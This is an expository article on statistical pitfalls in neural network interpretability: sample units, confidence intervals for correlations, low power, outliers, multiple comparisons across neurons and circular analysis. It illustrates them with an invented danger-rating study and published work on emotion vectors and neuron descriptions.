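# Statistical validity of correlation and variance claims in neural network interpretability

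## What an activation study measures and what it generalises to

Neural network interpretability is the attempt to explain how a network turns its input into its output by examining the numbers it computes on the way. In a common type of study, researchers run a language model on a set of texts, record some of those internal numbers, and report that they vary with a human rating, a category or the model's own behaviour. Strictly, the result applies only to the texts in the study, but readers usually take it to describe the model in general, including how it would handle texts that nobody ran. Whether the data support that broader reading is a statistical question that much of the field has left open. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of progress and open problems in that branch of statistics, warns that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative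 judgement, which invites cherry-picking and interpretations that fit only the inputs studied.

### One simple study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents how dangerous an activity is. She writes eight short prompts, each describing one activity, and asks volunteers to rate the danger from 0 to 10. Each prompt is an item, meaning one distinct stimulus. She then runs the model on all eight prompts. The model splits each prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, often thousands long, called its activation. This list is a vector, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

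A researcher has to choose a layer and a token position, and published studies differ in their choices. *Neural Transparency* (2025) uses the final token of the system prompt, the standing instruction that sets up a chatbot. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a single fixed position. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) averages over every token in the model's response and focuses on layer 20 of the 28 in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model.

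Next she needs a direction, a vector in activation space that stands for the concept. The usual recipe is subtraction. For a trait such as altruism, *Persona Vectors in Games* starts from pairs of responses, one meant to show the trait and one meant not to. A second language model rates each response from 0 to 100, and a pair stays in only if the positive response scores at least 50 and the negative one below 50. The direction v is then the average difference between the paired activations:

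v = (1/|S|) Σ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ)

Here Pᵢ and Nᵢ are the activations for the positive and negative responses in pair i, and |S| is the number of pairs. Projecting a new activation a onto v gives a score, s = a·v/‖v‖, which is how far a extends along v. For example, in two dimensions instead of thousands, an activation of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.8, 0.6) give 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. A direction used this way is a simple probe, meaning a small model or direction used to predict a label or quantity from activations.

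The last step is to compare scores with ratings. *Neural Transparency* does this by regression, layer by layer, with the intended strength of a trait on one side and the projection score on the other. In the invented danger study, where the direction comes from other texts, the data might look like this:

| Activity | Danger rating | Projection score |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a novel | 1 | 0.2 |
| Watering a garden | 2 | 0.9 |
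| Cycling in a park | 3 | 0.4 |
| Frying fish | 4 | 1.1 |
| Felling a small tree | 5 | 0.6 |
| Riding a motorcycle | 6 | 1.5 |
| Diving in a cave | 7 | 0.8 |
| Defusing a bomb | 8 | 2.5 |

Variance measures how spread out the scores are. Their average is 1.0. Squaring each score's distance from 1.0, adding the squares and dividing by seven (one less than the number of items) gives a variance of 0.53. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.73.

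The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. To calculate it, multiply each score's distance from the average score by the matching rating's distance from the average rating, add up the products, and divide by a term that removes the units. Here that is 9.2/√(3.72 × 42), or 0.74. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures how consistently one quantity rises with the other, whether the trend is straight or curved. Here it is 0.67. The bomb's score is far above all the others, which raises the Pearson correlation but doesn't affect Spearman beyond placing the bomb eighth.

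A standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would change if the researcher drew a fresh set of items. For an average, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items, which here is 0.73/√8 = 0.26. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the large-sample version, which is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With only eight items, the multiplier should be larger, about 2.36, so the interval for the average score runs from 0.39 to 1.61. For the correlation, the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.95 under the standard method, the Fisher transformation, which converts r to a scale where its error is close to normal.

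The p-value, here about 0.04, is the probability of a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if scores and ratings were unrelated in the population the sample came from. It is not the probability that the finding is wrong. The researcher could report the correlation of 0.74 as significant at the usual 0.05 cut-off, even though the interval runs from near zero to near one.

### Levels of data and the independent unit

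The danger study has one number per activity. Most real studies have many more, because a researcher can collect data at several nested levels. The scenario, a situation or template that yields several related items or responses, is a level between the single prompt and the whole model.

| Level | Example | A larger number supports a claim about |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in a response | Each word of one reply about cave diving | That reply |
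| Responses to a prompt | Twenty sampled replies to one prompt | The model's usual reply to that prompt |
| Prompts in a scenario | Ten wordings of the cave-diving situation | That situation, however someone words it |
| Scenarios | Cave diving, frying fish, felling a tree | Activities in general |
| Models | Several separately trained models | Language models in general |

With five scenarios, ten wordings of each, twenty replies to each wording and a hundred tokens per reply, the researcher holds 100,000 activations. For a claim about dangerous activities in general, she has five independent units, the independent unit being the level at which a study has separately sampled cases. (How far the other measurements sharpen the result is a matter of effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision.)

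Biologists have argued over this for decades, and their examples apply well here. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, imagine a test of whether male mice have heavier brains than females. Weighing one male brain and one female brain five times each produces ten data points, as does weighing five brains of each sex once. Only the second design tests the hypothesis, because the first includes only one animal of each sex, and no later analysis can fix that. They also show that the right unit depends on the hypothesis. A hundred mice from one outbred strain and a hundred from one inbred strain cannot test whether outbred mice are smarter than inbred mice, because the claim is about strains and the sample contains only one of each kind.

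The same data can have different independent units depending on the claim. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) gives the example of a sample that falls into 100 groups. If those are all the groups in the population, and the study sampled randomly from that population, the ordinary standard error is correct. If the population has 1,000 groups and the study drew 100 of them, the ordinary standard error is wrong, and the correct one has to account for the 900 groups left out. The same reasoning applies to scenarios in activation studies. A company that only wants to know how its model behaves in its own twelve customer-service templates can treat those twelve as the whole population, but a paper about customer service in general has to treat them as a sample.

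Generalisation across models, the top level, gets the least attention. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and asks what a finding in one instance implies about others. Researchers have not settled what would count as a representative sample of language models. Trott borrows a distinction from psychology between idiographic work, which characterises one case, and nomothetic work, which seeks general laws. Mapping a mechanism in GPT-2 is good idiographic work, but as evidence about language models in general it has a sample size of one, however many prompts the study used.

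### Does a deterministic network need statistics?

A trained network is a fixed calculation that gives the same activation each time it is run on the same prompt. Repeated runs therefore have no variation for a standard error to describe, unlike repeated weighings of a mouse, which differ because the mouse changes from day to day and the scale has errors.

A model's activations on a fixed text are nearly identical from run to run. Its written answers vary because software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, but computing an activation involves no such draw. Some numerical noise remains. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial language models give varying results even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several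 users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can alter the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. The effect is small. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), changes in the computing set-up typically shifted the probability of the same token by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in the number format BF16, and by less than 0.1 point in the more precise FP16.

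Even with this noise at zero, the objection fails because the uncertainty comes from which eight activities the researcher chose out of all those she might have chosen. Every score is exact, but if she had left out the bomb, r would have been 0.56 instead of 0.74.

Miller puts this formally for the questions in a model evaluation, treating them as draws from a much larger unseen population of questions. The variance of the average score over n independent questions is

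(Var(x) + E[σ²])/n

where Var(x) is the variation in expected score from question to question and E[σ²] is the average randomness in the answers to a given question. Determinism removes the second term and leaves the first alone. Take right-or-wrong questions whose difficulty is spread evenly from hopeless to certain. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, so getting rid of all the randomness in the answers, by scoring the model's probabilities directly, still leaves a third of the variance. Forcing determinism by setting the temperature to zero can be worse. In Miller's true-or-false example, every question becomes a sure success or a sure failure, and Var(x) triples to 1/4. That equals the whole of the original variance (1/12 + 1/6), so the model has become deterministic and the average is no more precise than before.

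In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) computed how much each connection inside GPT-2 small contributes to the model's output by replacing the connection's value with the one it would have under an altered input. The result is exact for one input and one alteration, but across inputs from the same task, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. With that much variation, an average over 25 independent inputs has a standard error of a tenth of the mean effect. The study covered only one small model and two simple language tasks because the exact calculation takes a lot of computation, but it is hard to see why larger models on messier tasks would vary less.

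The objection is correct when the data cover the whole population that the claim is about. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a researcher who has data on all 50 American states and asks how an average differs between two groups of them. She can calculate the difference exactly, so its standard error should be zero. The same holds for an activation study that makes a claim only about the items it lists, such as that scores and ratings correlated at 0.74 on these eight prompts in this model. That claim doesn't need a p-value. When a random sample covers only part of the population, the uncertainty shrinks as that part grows. If N units are sampled out of n, the usual variance is multiplied by 1 − N/n, so a random 150 of a company's 200 fixed prompts leave a quarter of the usual variance and half the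 usual standard error.

Abadie and colleagues object to adopting by default whatever population the formula assumes, and activation studies are prone to this. The danger researcher thought up her activities rather than sampling them at random, and people asked for dangerous activities tend to think of vivid ones. The interval from 0.07 to 0.95 accounts for chance variation in sampling from some population of activities like hers, but not for the difference between that population and the one in her conclusion.

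### Explanations as estimates

A correlation computed from eight prompts is an estimate, and so is nearly everything else an interpretability method produces. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) build a general account on this idea in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They treat an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler description that should correctly answer some set of questions about the network. The researcher specifies the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed (a direction, a probe, a subnetwork) and a measure of error. The method then works from finitely many computational traces, which are records of the network's activations and outputs on particular inputs, sometimes with an intervention, so its result is an estimate of the best explanation. They want researchers to state the uncertainty of this estimate and test it against explicit alternatives, such as the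 result of the same analysis on a network with random weights.

An estimate can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is error that remains on average over many datasets. For example, vivid activities might make the correlation too high every time. The variance of an estimate is how much it changes from one dataset to another, as r did without the bomb. Adding independent items reduces variance but not bias. A claim can also be wrong when the estimate is sound, if the claim is about something the estimate doesn't measure. For example, a probe that predicts danger ratings from activations shows that the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it. In *Position*, Bordt et al. (2025) also treat explainable machine learning as applied statistics, and they complain that papers scarcely discuss how their explanations relate to the questions people have about the world.

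The most awkward of these problems is identifiability, which is whether even unlimited data could single out one answer. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If either node is switched off, the output still equals X. Three explanations of what produces the output, "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it", therefore fit perfectly on every input, so testing more inputs cannot decide between them. Preferring the smallest explanation does not settle it either, because A and B are the same size.

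Intervening on one node at a time distinguishes the explanations. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the explanation that involves only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that involves only A in the same way. The explanation that involves both nodes is consistent with both results. In this example the researcher knows which interventions to try, but in a large network finding them is the hard part.

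The danger study has a milder form of the same weakness. Its dangerous activities are also the rare ones, so a direction that tracked how unusual an activity is could produce much the same table. Eighty more activities chosen in the same way would not separate danger from rarity. Adding activities that are common but dangerous, such as commuting by motorway, and ones that are rare but safe, such as tuning harpsichords, might separate them.

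## How few items limit a correlation

The danger study found a correlation of 0.74 across eight activities, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.95. An interval that wide is normal for eight items, even when the correlation looks strong.

### The Fisher interval

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so an estimate of 0.70 has more room to be too high than too low. The simplest interval ignores this. It takes (1 − r²)/√(n − 1) as the standard error of r and goes 1.96 standard errors either way. For r = 0.70 and eight items, that gives 0.32 to 1.08, which includes impossible values. The Fisher transformation avoids the problem by stretching the scale near its ends:

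z = artanh r = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

If scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution, the error in z = artanh(r) is close to normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) whatever the true correlation. The researcher computes an interval for z and converts its ends back to correlations with tanh. For r = 0.70 and n = 8, z is 0.867 and its standard error is 1/√5 = 0.447. The 95% interval is therefore −0.009 to 1.744 for z, and −0.01 to 0.94 for r.

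| Items | 95% interval when r = 0.70 | Smallest r that reaches p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.01 to 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.21 to 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 45 | 0.51 to 0.82 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 250 | 0.63 to 0.76 | 0.12 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval on the z scale requires quadrupling n − 3, where n is the number of items, so a researcher with eight items needs 23. The 15 extra items have to be new activities, not rewordings of the first eight.

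### Emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, includes a comparison that suits this calculation. The researchers looked for directions that represent emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's language models. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write short stories in which a character feels each emotion without naming it. Each word got 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 stories in all. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. A word's emotion vector is the average over its stories minus the average across all the emotions. They also removed directions that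 accounted for much of the variation in emotionally neutral text. In other experiments, they related the vectors to the model's preferences among 64 activities and added them to its activations to change its behavior, a method called steering.

The team used principal component analysis to see how the 171 vectors are organised. This method finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Russell and Mehrabian published human ratings of both in 1977, covering 45 of the 171 words. For these 45 words, positions along the first component correlated with valence at 0.81, and positions along the second correlated with arousal at 0.66.

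With 45 items, the standard error of z is 1/√42 = 0.154. The interval is 0.68 to 0.89 for valence and 0.45 to 0.80 for arousal. Both intervals are far from zero, so chance is a poor explanation for either match. The size of the arousal match is much less certain, since a correlation of 0.45 would leave 80% of the variation in the ratings unexplained, while a correlation of 0.80 would leave only 36%. The 205,000 stories make each word's vector more precise, but they don't reduce this uncertainty because the comparison still has 45 points.

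These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes 45 independent words. The full list includes near-synonyms such as "afraid", "frightened", "scared" and "terrified", or "angry", "furious", "irate" and "mad". Sofroniew and colleagues report that synonyms cluster together, and when they sorted the 171 vectors into ten groups, three groups (fear, anger and despair) contained 98 of them. If the model places "afraid" too far along the arousal axis, it probably does the same with "scared", so the second word mostly repeats the first one's error. How much this affects the 45 shared words is unknown. If their effective sample size were 20, the intervals would widen to 0.57 to 0.92 for valence and 0.31 to 0.85 for arousal.

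The team calls the comparison a "sanity check" on the vectors and expects that a simple text-embedding model applied to the same stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might give similar results. The data are well suited to a sanity check, which only requires the correlations to be clearly positive. They would not support fine comparisons, such as ranking two models by how closely they follow human arousal ratings.

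*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated the analysis on a version of Google's Gemma with the same 45 words and found correlations of 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. The valence interval for Gemma is 0.54 to 0.84, which overlaps most of Claude's. Because both results rely on the same words, any peculiarity of those words could affect both. The arousal result also depends on which words are used to compute the components. When they come from the 45 rated words alone instead of all 171, arousal no longer lines up with the second component. The Fisher interval doesn't include this uncertainty because it treats the axis as fixed.

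The choice of stories also affects the result. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) tested two small open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on stories written by each. Valence replicated in every combination of model and stories, but the direction found for it changed with the stories, and Gemma's stories gave cleaner directions in both models.

### Low power and inflated results

A study's power is its probability of getting a significant result when the effect is real. If the true correlation between scores and danger ratings is 0.50, a study with eight activities has a power of only about one quarter, because the sample correlation r has to reach 0.71 to be significant.

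Studies that do find the correlation overestimate it, because a positive result must be at least 0.71 to be significant. That is at least 40% above the true value, and these results average about 0.8. For a true correlation of 0.30, power drops to about 11% and a significant positive result is more than double the true value. If researchers publish only their significant findings, readers see a series of strong correlations that agree with one another and are all too high. The danger study's 0.74 is just above the threshold, so a much weaker true correlation could easily have produced it.

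Small studies are also a poor basis for planning larger ones. *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013) gives the example of a correlation of 0.40 from 25 people, which is significant at p = 0.047 but has a 90% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.65. A replication with 80% power would need 46 people if the true value is 0.40, 16 if it is 0.65, and 1,599 if it is 0.07.

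Low power also makes null results uninformative. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) had 1,200 cases on each side of its main comparison, giving it power above 99%. But it addressed a side question, whether there was a ceiling effect, with a correlation across only six models. The correlation was −0.16, with an interval of roughly −0.85 to 0.70. The paper rightly calls this inconclusive instead of treating it as evidence against the effect. It estimates that detecting a correlation of 0.50 with 80% power would take about 29 models, but it recommends only 15 to 20 for future work, which would leave a good chance of missing a real correlation of that size.

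Small samples have been a problem in language-model research for years. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card and colleagues, 2020) reported that experiments on GLUE, a popular set of language tests, had too little statistical power and exaggerated their effects. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting a software library for comparing models, also says that many standard test sets are too small to support the differences that papers claim. These findings concern accuracy scores, not activations, but activation studies often have far fewer items than benchmarks do.

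*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* repeats an example from Miller in which collecting more responses per question cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. A researcher correlating activations with ratings needs more texts instead, because a second run on a fixed text gives almost exactly the same activation. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a study plan, recommends simulating the whole design before collecting data instead of calculating power afterwards. Power calculated afterwards from the observed correlation adds nothing because it is just the p-value in another form.

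### One extreme item, and the range of the rest

Suppose seven activities are household chores with an average danger rating of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and their projection scores are uncorrelated with their ratings. A researcher then adds an eighth activity, defusing a bomb, with a rating of 7. If its projection score is also five standard deviations above the average chore, the correlation over all eight items is 0.78, with p = 0.02. The bomb item produces this entire correlation, so the result is effectively a comparison between one bomb and seven chores.

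The spread of the other items matters as well. Suppose scores rise with ratings in a straight line, with the same scatter around the line everywhere. If a researcher chooses items whose ratings have u times the original standard deviation, a correlation of r becomes

ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation is 0.70, halving the spread lowers it to 0.44 and doubling the spread raises it to 0.89, even though the relation between danger and activation hasn't changed. Two studies can therefore report very different correlations for the same model because one used everyday activities and the other included extreme ones. The slope of the line doesn't change with the spread, so it is often better to compare slopes, provided both studies measure scores and ratings in the same units.

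Emotion words vary widely in pleasantness, and many are plainly pleasant or plainly unpleasant, which alone could produce a high correlation. If half the words were pleasant and half unpleasant, and the two halves lay about four standard deviations apart on both measures (using the spread within each half), r would be 0.81 even if the model ordered the words within each half at random. Correlating scores and ratings separately within the pleasant and the unpleasant words would show whether the model tracks degrees of pleasantness or only separates pleasant words from unpleasant ones.

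### Pearson, Spearman and the bootstrap

Using ranks limits the influence of an extreme item. In the example with the bomb, if the chores' ranks are also unrelated, the Spearman correlation over all eight items is 0.33, while the Pearson correlation is 0.78. The gap is smaller in the original danger study, but Pearson's 0.74 is significant at the 0.05 level and Spearman's 0.67, with an approximate interval of −0.10 to 0.94, is not. When a conclusion depends on which coefficient a paper reports, the data are too limited to support it.

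The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without assuming a normal distribution. The researcher draws eight activities at random from her eight, with repeats allowed, and recalculates r. She does this thousands of times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. About 34% of these samples, (7/8)⁸, leave out the bomb, so the interval reflects how much the result depends on it. However, the bootstrap is unreliable with only eight items, and it can't account for an item like the bomb if she never included it. It also treats near-synonyms as separate items unless she draws them in groups.

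Researchers disagree about how much non-normal data matter. Some hold that only outliers and dependence between items cause serious problems, and that anyone who is worried can switch to Spearman. Critics reply that the evidence for this comes from simulations in which the two quantities are unrelated, where the usual test works in large samples whatever the shape of the data. The correct width of an interval around a substantial correlation, however, depends on how heavy the tails are. For example, if scores and ratings jointly follow a t distribution with six degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution does, the variance of z in large samples is twice what Fisher's formula gives. A supposed 95% interval then contains the true correlation only about 83% of the time. These critics prefer to bootstrap the Pearson correlation, since Spearman measures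 something else.

The objection is right about intervals, but how much it matters depends on the data. When Schönbrodt and Perugini repeated their simulations with the moderately skewed distributions of real psychological tests, the required sample sizes rose by a median of only 1.7%. They did not test extreme departures from normality, which some activations show. For example, the activations of a neuron that is inactive on nearly every text and very active on a few have a distribution with far heavier tails than exam scores do. Plotting the points is the quickest way to check whether the data are that extreme.

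### When a correlation settles

Schönbrodt and Perugini studied how a correlation changes as cases are added one at a time. In one of their own datasets, two questionnaire scales correlated at 0.69 after 20 people and at 0.26 after all 274. Both correlations were significant at p < 0.001. The estimate stayed within 0.1 of its final value only from the 161st person onward.

To find out how typical this is, they simulated populations with known correlations and drew 100,000 samples from each, adding cases one at a time from 20 to 1,000. They recorded when each running estimate entered a corridor around the true value and stayed there. For a true correlation of 0.2, about the average in personality research, 80% of the samples had settled within ±0.1 by 238 cases. This result is the basis for their widely repeated advice that samples should approach 250.

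That number is a poor rule for activation studies, where correlations are often larger. At a true correlation of 0.7, the same standard requires 65 cases, and settling within ±0.1 in 95% of samples requires 129. In *corEvol*, the repository for the paper's code, nicebread explains a correction to the paper. The corridor was supposed to be on the Fisher z scale, but a misplaced parenthesis left it on the ordinary r scale. On the z scale, about 260 cases are needed whatever the true correlation, as expected, because the standard error depends only on n. According to the correction, the r scale is the better choice anyway. On that scale, moving from 0.90 to 0.95 counts the same as moving from 0.10 to 0.15.

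Noise in the ratings increases the number of items needed. It multiplies the expected correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, so if 64% of the variation in average danger ratings is real, a true correlation of 0.875 shows up as 0.70. Dividing by 0.8 corrects this but also magnifies the sampling error. *At what sample size do latent variable correlations stabilize?* (2019) simulated correlations corrected for measurement error and found that they need close to 490 cases to stabilize in typical research.

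### Estimating a correlation from few human labels

Activations are easy to collect but human labels are expensive, which is why so many studies have few items. The expense is especially clear in work that gives a single neuron a short description, such as "lizards". In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) judge a description by the Pearson correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across a whole set of images. Labelling 50,000 images for one neuron and one description costs about $600, according to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the project page for the later conference version.

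The usual shortcut is to show raters only the images that activate the neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of highly activating images that the description covers. A description as broad as "a picture of something" would get a perfect score for every neuron. A description that is too narrow can also score well. If a neuron responds most strongly to green lizards and more weakly to brown ones, all its top images fit "green lizards", and raters never see the brown ones.

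Labelling a random sample of images avoids both mistakes but fails for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain lizards, a random sample of 180 will include none of those 50 about 84% of the time. Every label is then zero, so the correlation can't be calculated.

Oikarinen and colleagues use importance sampling instead. A correlation is an average of products, one per image, of the standardised activation and the standardised label. Most of the products are close to zero, and a few large ones determine the result. The method picks images with probability proportional to the expected size of their product. To correct for this uneven sampling, an image ten times as likely to be picked counts for a tenth as much. The labels aren't known in advance, so SigLIP, an image–text model, estimates them first. In the conference version, a fifth of the probability is spread evenly across all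 images, which caps each weight at five and stops one unlikely pick from dominating the estimate.

Raters make mistakes as well, about 23% of the time on the crowdsourcing platform the team used. If 10 of 1,000 images contain the concept, a single rater would correctly mark about 8 of them and wrongly mark about 228 others. The team therefore calculates the probability that the concept is present given all the ratings. If 5% of images contain the concept and two of three raters say yes to an image, a majority vote counts the concept as present, but the probability is only 15%. If all three say yes, the probability is 66%.

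Together, the two techniques cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by a factor of about 40. The remaining error depends on how accurate SigLIP's guesses are. A simulation tested this on 2,048 neurons, with error-free labels for 180 images each. For the 1,059 neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognised best, the average error was 68% of the true correlation with random sampling and 9% with guided sampling. For the 217 neurons whose concepts SigLIP could hardly recognise, it was about 27% with either method. With three human raters per image, the team expected an error of 20% to 25% from 180 images. The best describing method in the full study averaged a correlation of about 0.2, so a typical error for a neuron at that level would be 0.04 or 0.05. This is precise enough to show that most of the descriptions capture only a small part of what the neurons do.

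The weights correct for favouring extreme images, which would otherwise inflate the correlation, just as adding very dangerous activities does. The danger researcher can't apply the same correction because she made up her eight activities and doesn't know how likely she was to think of each one. If she drew activities from a large list with known probabilities, she could oversample the dangerous ones and use weights to estimate the correlation for the whole list.

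## Searching many neurons, layers and probes for a match

So far the danger researcher has tested one direction, which she chose before looking at the ratings. Suppose instead that she has no direction in mind. She collects ratings for twelve activities, records all 4,096 neurons in one layer (a neuron here is a single coordinate of the activation), and looks for neurons that correlate with the ratings. If the neurons are independent and none has anything to do with danger, about 205 of them (5%) will still pass the usual test. The strongest correlation, positive or negative, will typically be around 0.87. If she had tested only that neuron, a correlation of 0.87 across twelve items would have a p-value of about 0.0002.

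| Items | Correlation with p = 0.05 for one neuron | Typical largest correlation among 4,096 unrelated neurons | Correlation needed after Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Using more items lowers the largest correlation expected by chance, but about 205 neurons still pass at 0.05. Searching 32 layers of the same size raises the typical largest chance correlation for twelve items to about 0.94. The token positions and averaging methods she tried also count as candidates, including those she dropped.

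### Correcting for the search

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 4,096 neurons, each one needs a p-value below 0.05/4,096, or about 0.000012. This controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false positive in the whole search, however the neurons are related to each other. But it also reduces statistical power. With twelve items, a neuron whose true correlation with danger is 0.70 has only about a 1% chance of reaching the required 0.93, though with 200 items it would almost certainly pass the corrected test.

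A researcher who wants a shortlist for further study can accept a few false positives and control the false discovery rate, which is their expected share among the neurons she selects. Suppose 100 of the 4,096 neurons track danger and an uncorrected test at 0.05 catches 80 of them. The test also selects about 200 of the others, so 71% of her list is false positives. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the false discovery rate she will accept. She keeps the first k neurons. If she keeps 100 at q = 0.05, the largest of their p-values can be at most 0.0012, which is 100 times the Bonferroni threshold. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below q when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. In *Topological FDR for neuroimaging*, Chumbley,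 Worsley and colleagues (2010) applied this control to peaks of activity in simulated brain images. They detected more peaks than with family-wise control, with only a small increase in false positives.

Neurons in a real layer often rise and fall together, which makes Bonferroni stricter than it needs to be. A permutation test adapts to this. The researcher shuffles the twelve ratings among the activities, recalculates all 4,096 correlations and records the largest. She repeats this B times and calculates

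p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one)/(B + 1)

Each shuffle leaves the relations among the neurons intact, so the shuffled maxima reflect how many effectively different candidates the layer contains. The shuffle has to come before the search, because if she first picks the best neuron and then shuffles the ratings for that neuron alone, she gets the misleading 0.0002 again.

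### A probe with more dimensions than items

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. Fitting one exactly to twelve ratings means solving Aw = y, where each row of A is one activity's activation, w is the vector of weights and y is the vector of ratings. This gives twelve equations with 4,096 unknowns. Unless the twelve activations are linearly dependent, the equations have infinitely many exact solutions whatever the ratings are, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the layer represents danger. For example, if two activities have activations (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the weights (3, 8, 0) reproduce ratings of 3 and 8, and the weights (8, 3, 0) reproduce the same ratings swapped.

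Yes-or-no labels are even easier to fit. In d dimensions, a linear boundary can separate any labelling of d + 1 points, provided the points are in general position (no unlucky alignments). With 4,096 dimensions, it can separate any labelling of 4,097 prompts and half of all possible labellings of 8,194 prompts.

Probes can still be useful. *High-Dimensional Statistics* concludes that the number of dimensions is seldom the real obstacle, because structure such as sparsity (only a few coordinates matter) can make estimation possible. But the researcher has to test the probe on items it was not fitted to, and keep closely related prompts together in either the fitting set or the test set.

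Held-out accuracy can also mislead a researcher who uses it to choose a layer. Suppose she tests probes from 32 layers, each on 50 held-out prompts with two equally common labels, and all the probes perform at chance. Each probe's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so if the layers were independent, the best would score about 65% on average. Similarity between neighbouring layers reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it.

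### Circular analysis

Reporting that 65% as the best layer's accuracy would be circular analysis, or double dipping, which means using the same data to choose what to measure and to measure it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example with biological neurons. An experimenter finds no overall change in firing rate after a manipulation, so she splits the neurons by their activity beforehand. The quiet neurons now seem to have sped up and the active ones to have slowed down. But each neuron's first measurement was partly chance. The quiet group tends to include neurons that happened to fire less than usual, and the active group neurons that happened to fire more, so both groups would tend to move back toward their usual rates even if the manipulation had no effect.

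In the danger study, circularity also invalidates the confidence interval. The Fisher interval for a correlation of 0.87 from twelve items is 0.59 to 0.96. But if none of the 4,096 neurons is related to the ratings, the true correlation for the selected neuron is zero, far below that interval. The formula assumes that the researcher chose the neuron without looking at these ratings. She can satisfy that assumption by choosing the neuron on one set of activities and measuring its correlation on another. A probe study that also selects a layer needs three sets: one to fit the probes, one to choose the layer and one to report the accuracy.

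### The salmon and the "voodoo" dispute

Both problems drew attention in brain imaging in 2009. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels, and the standard analysis tests each one separately. That year, researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people in social situations, and an uncorrected analysis found voxels that seemed to respond. After correction for multiple comparisons, there were no active clusters. *Go Figure*, an article on images in neuroscience, points out that the study's whole message was that researchers should correct. But the study's only figure showed the uncorrected result, and people have often misquoted the study as proof that brain scans are unreliable. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier count in which 41% of 241 studies published between 2007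 and 2012 reported no formal correction.

Edward Vul and three co-authors started the other dispute with an article originally titled "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". They argued that many published correlations between brain activity and personality or emotion were grossly inflated, because researchers had picked voxels that correlated highly and then reported those same correlations.

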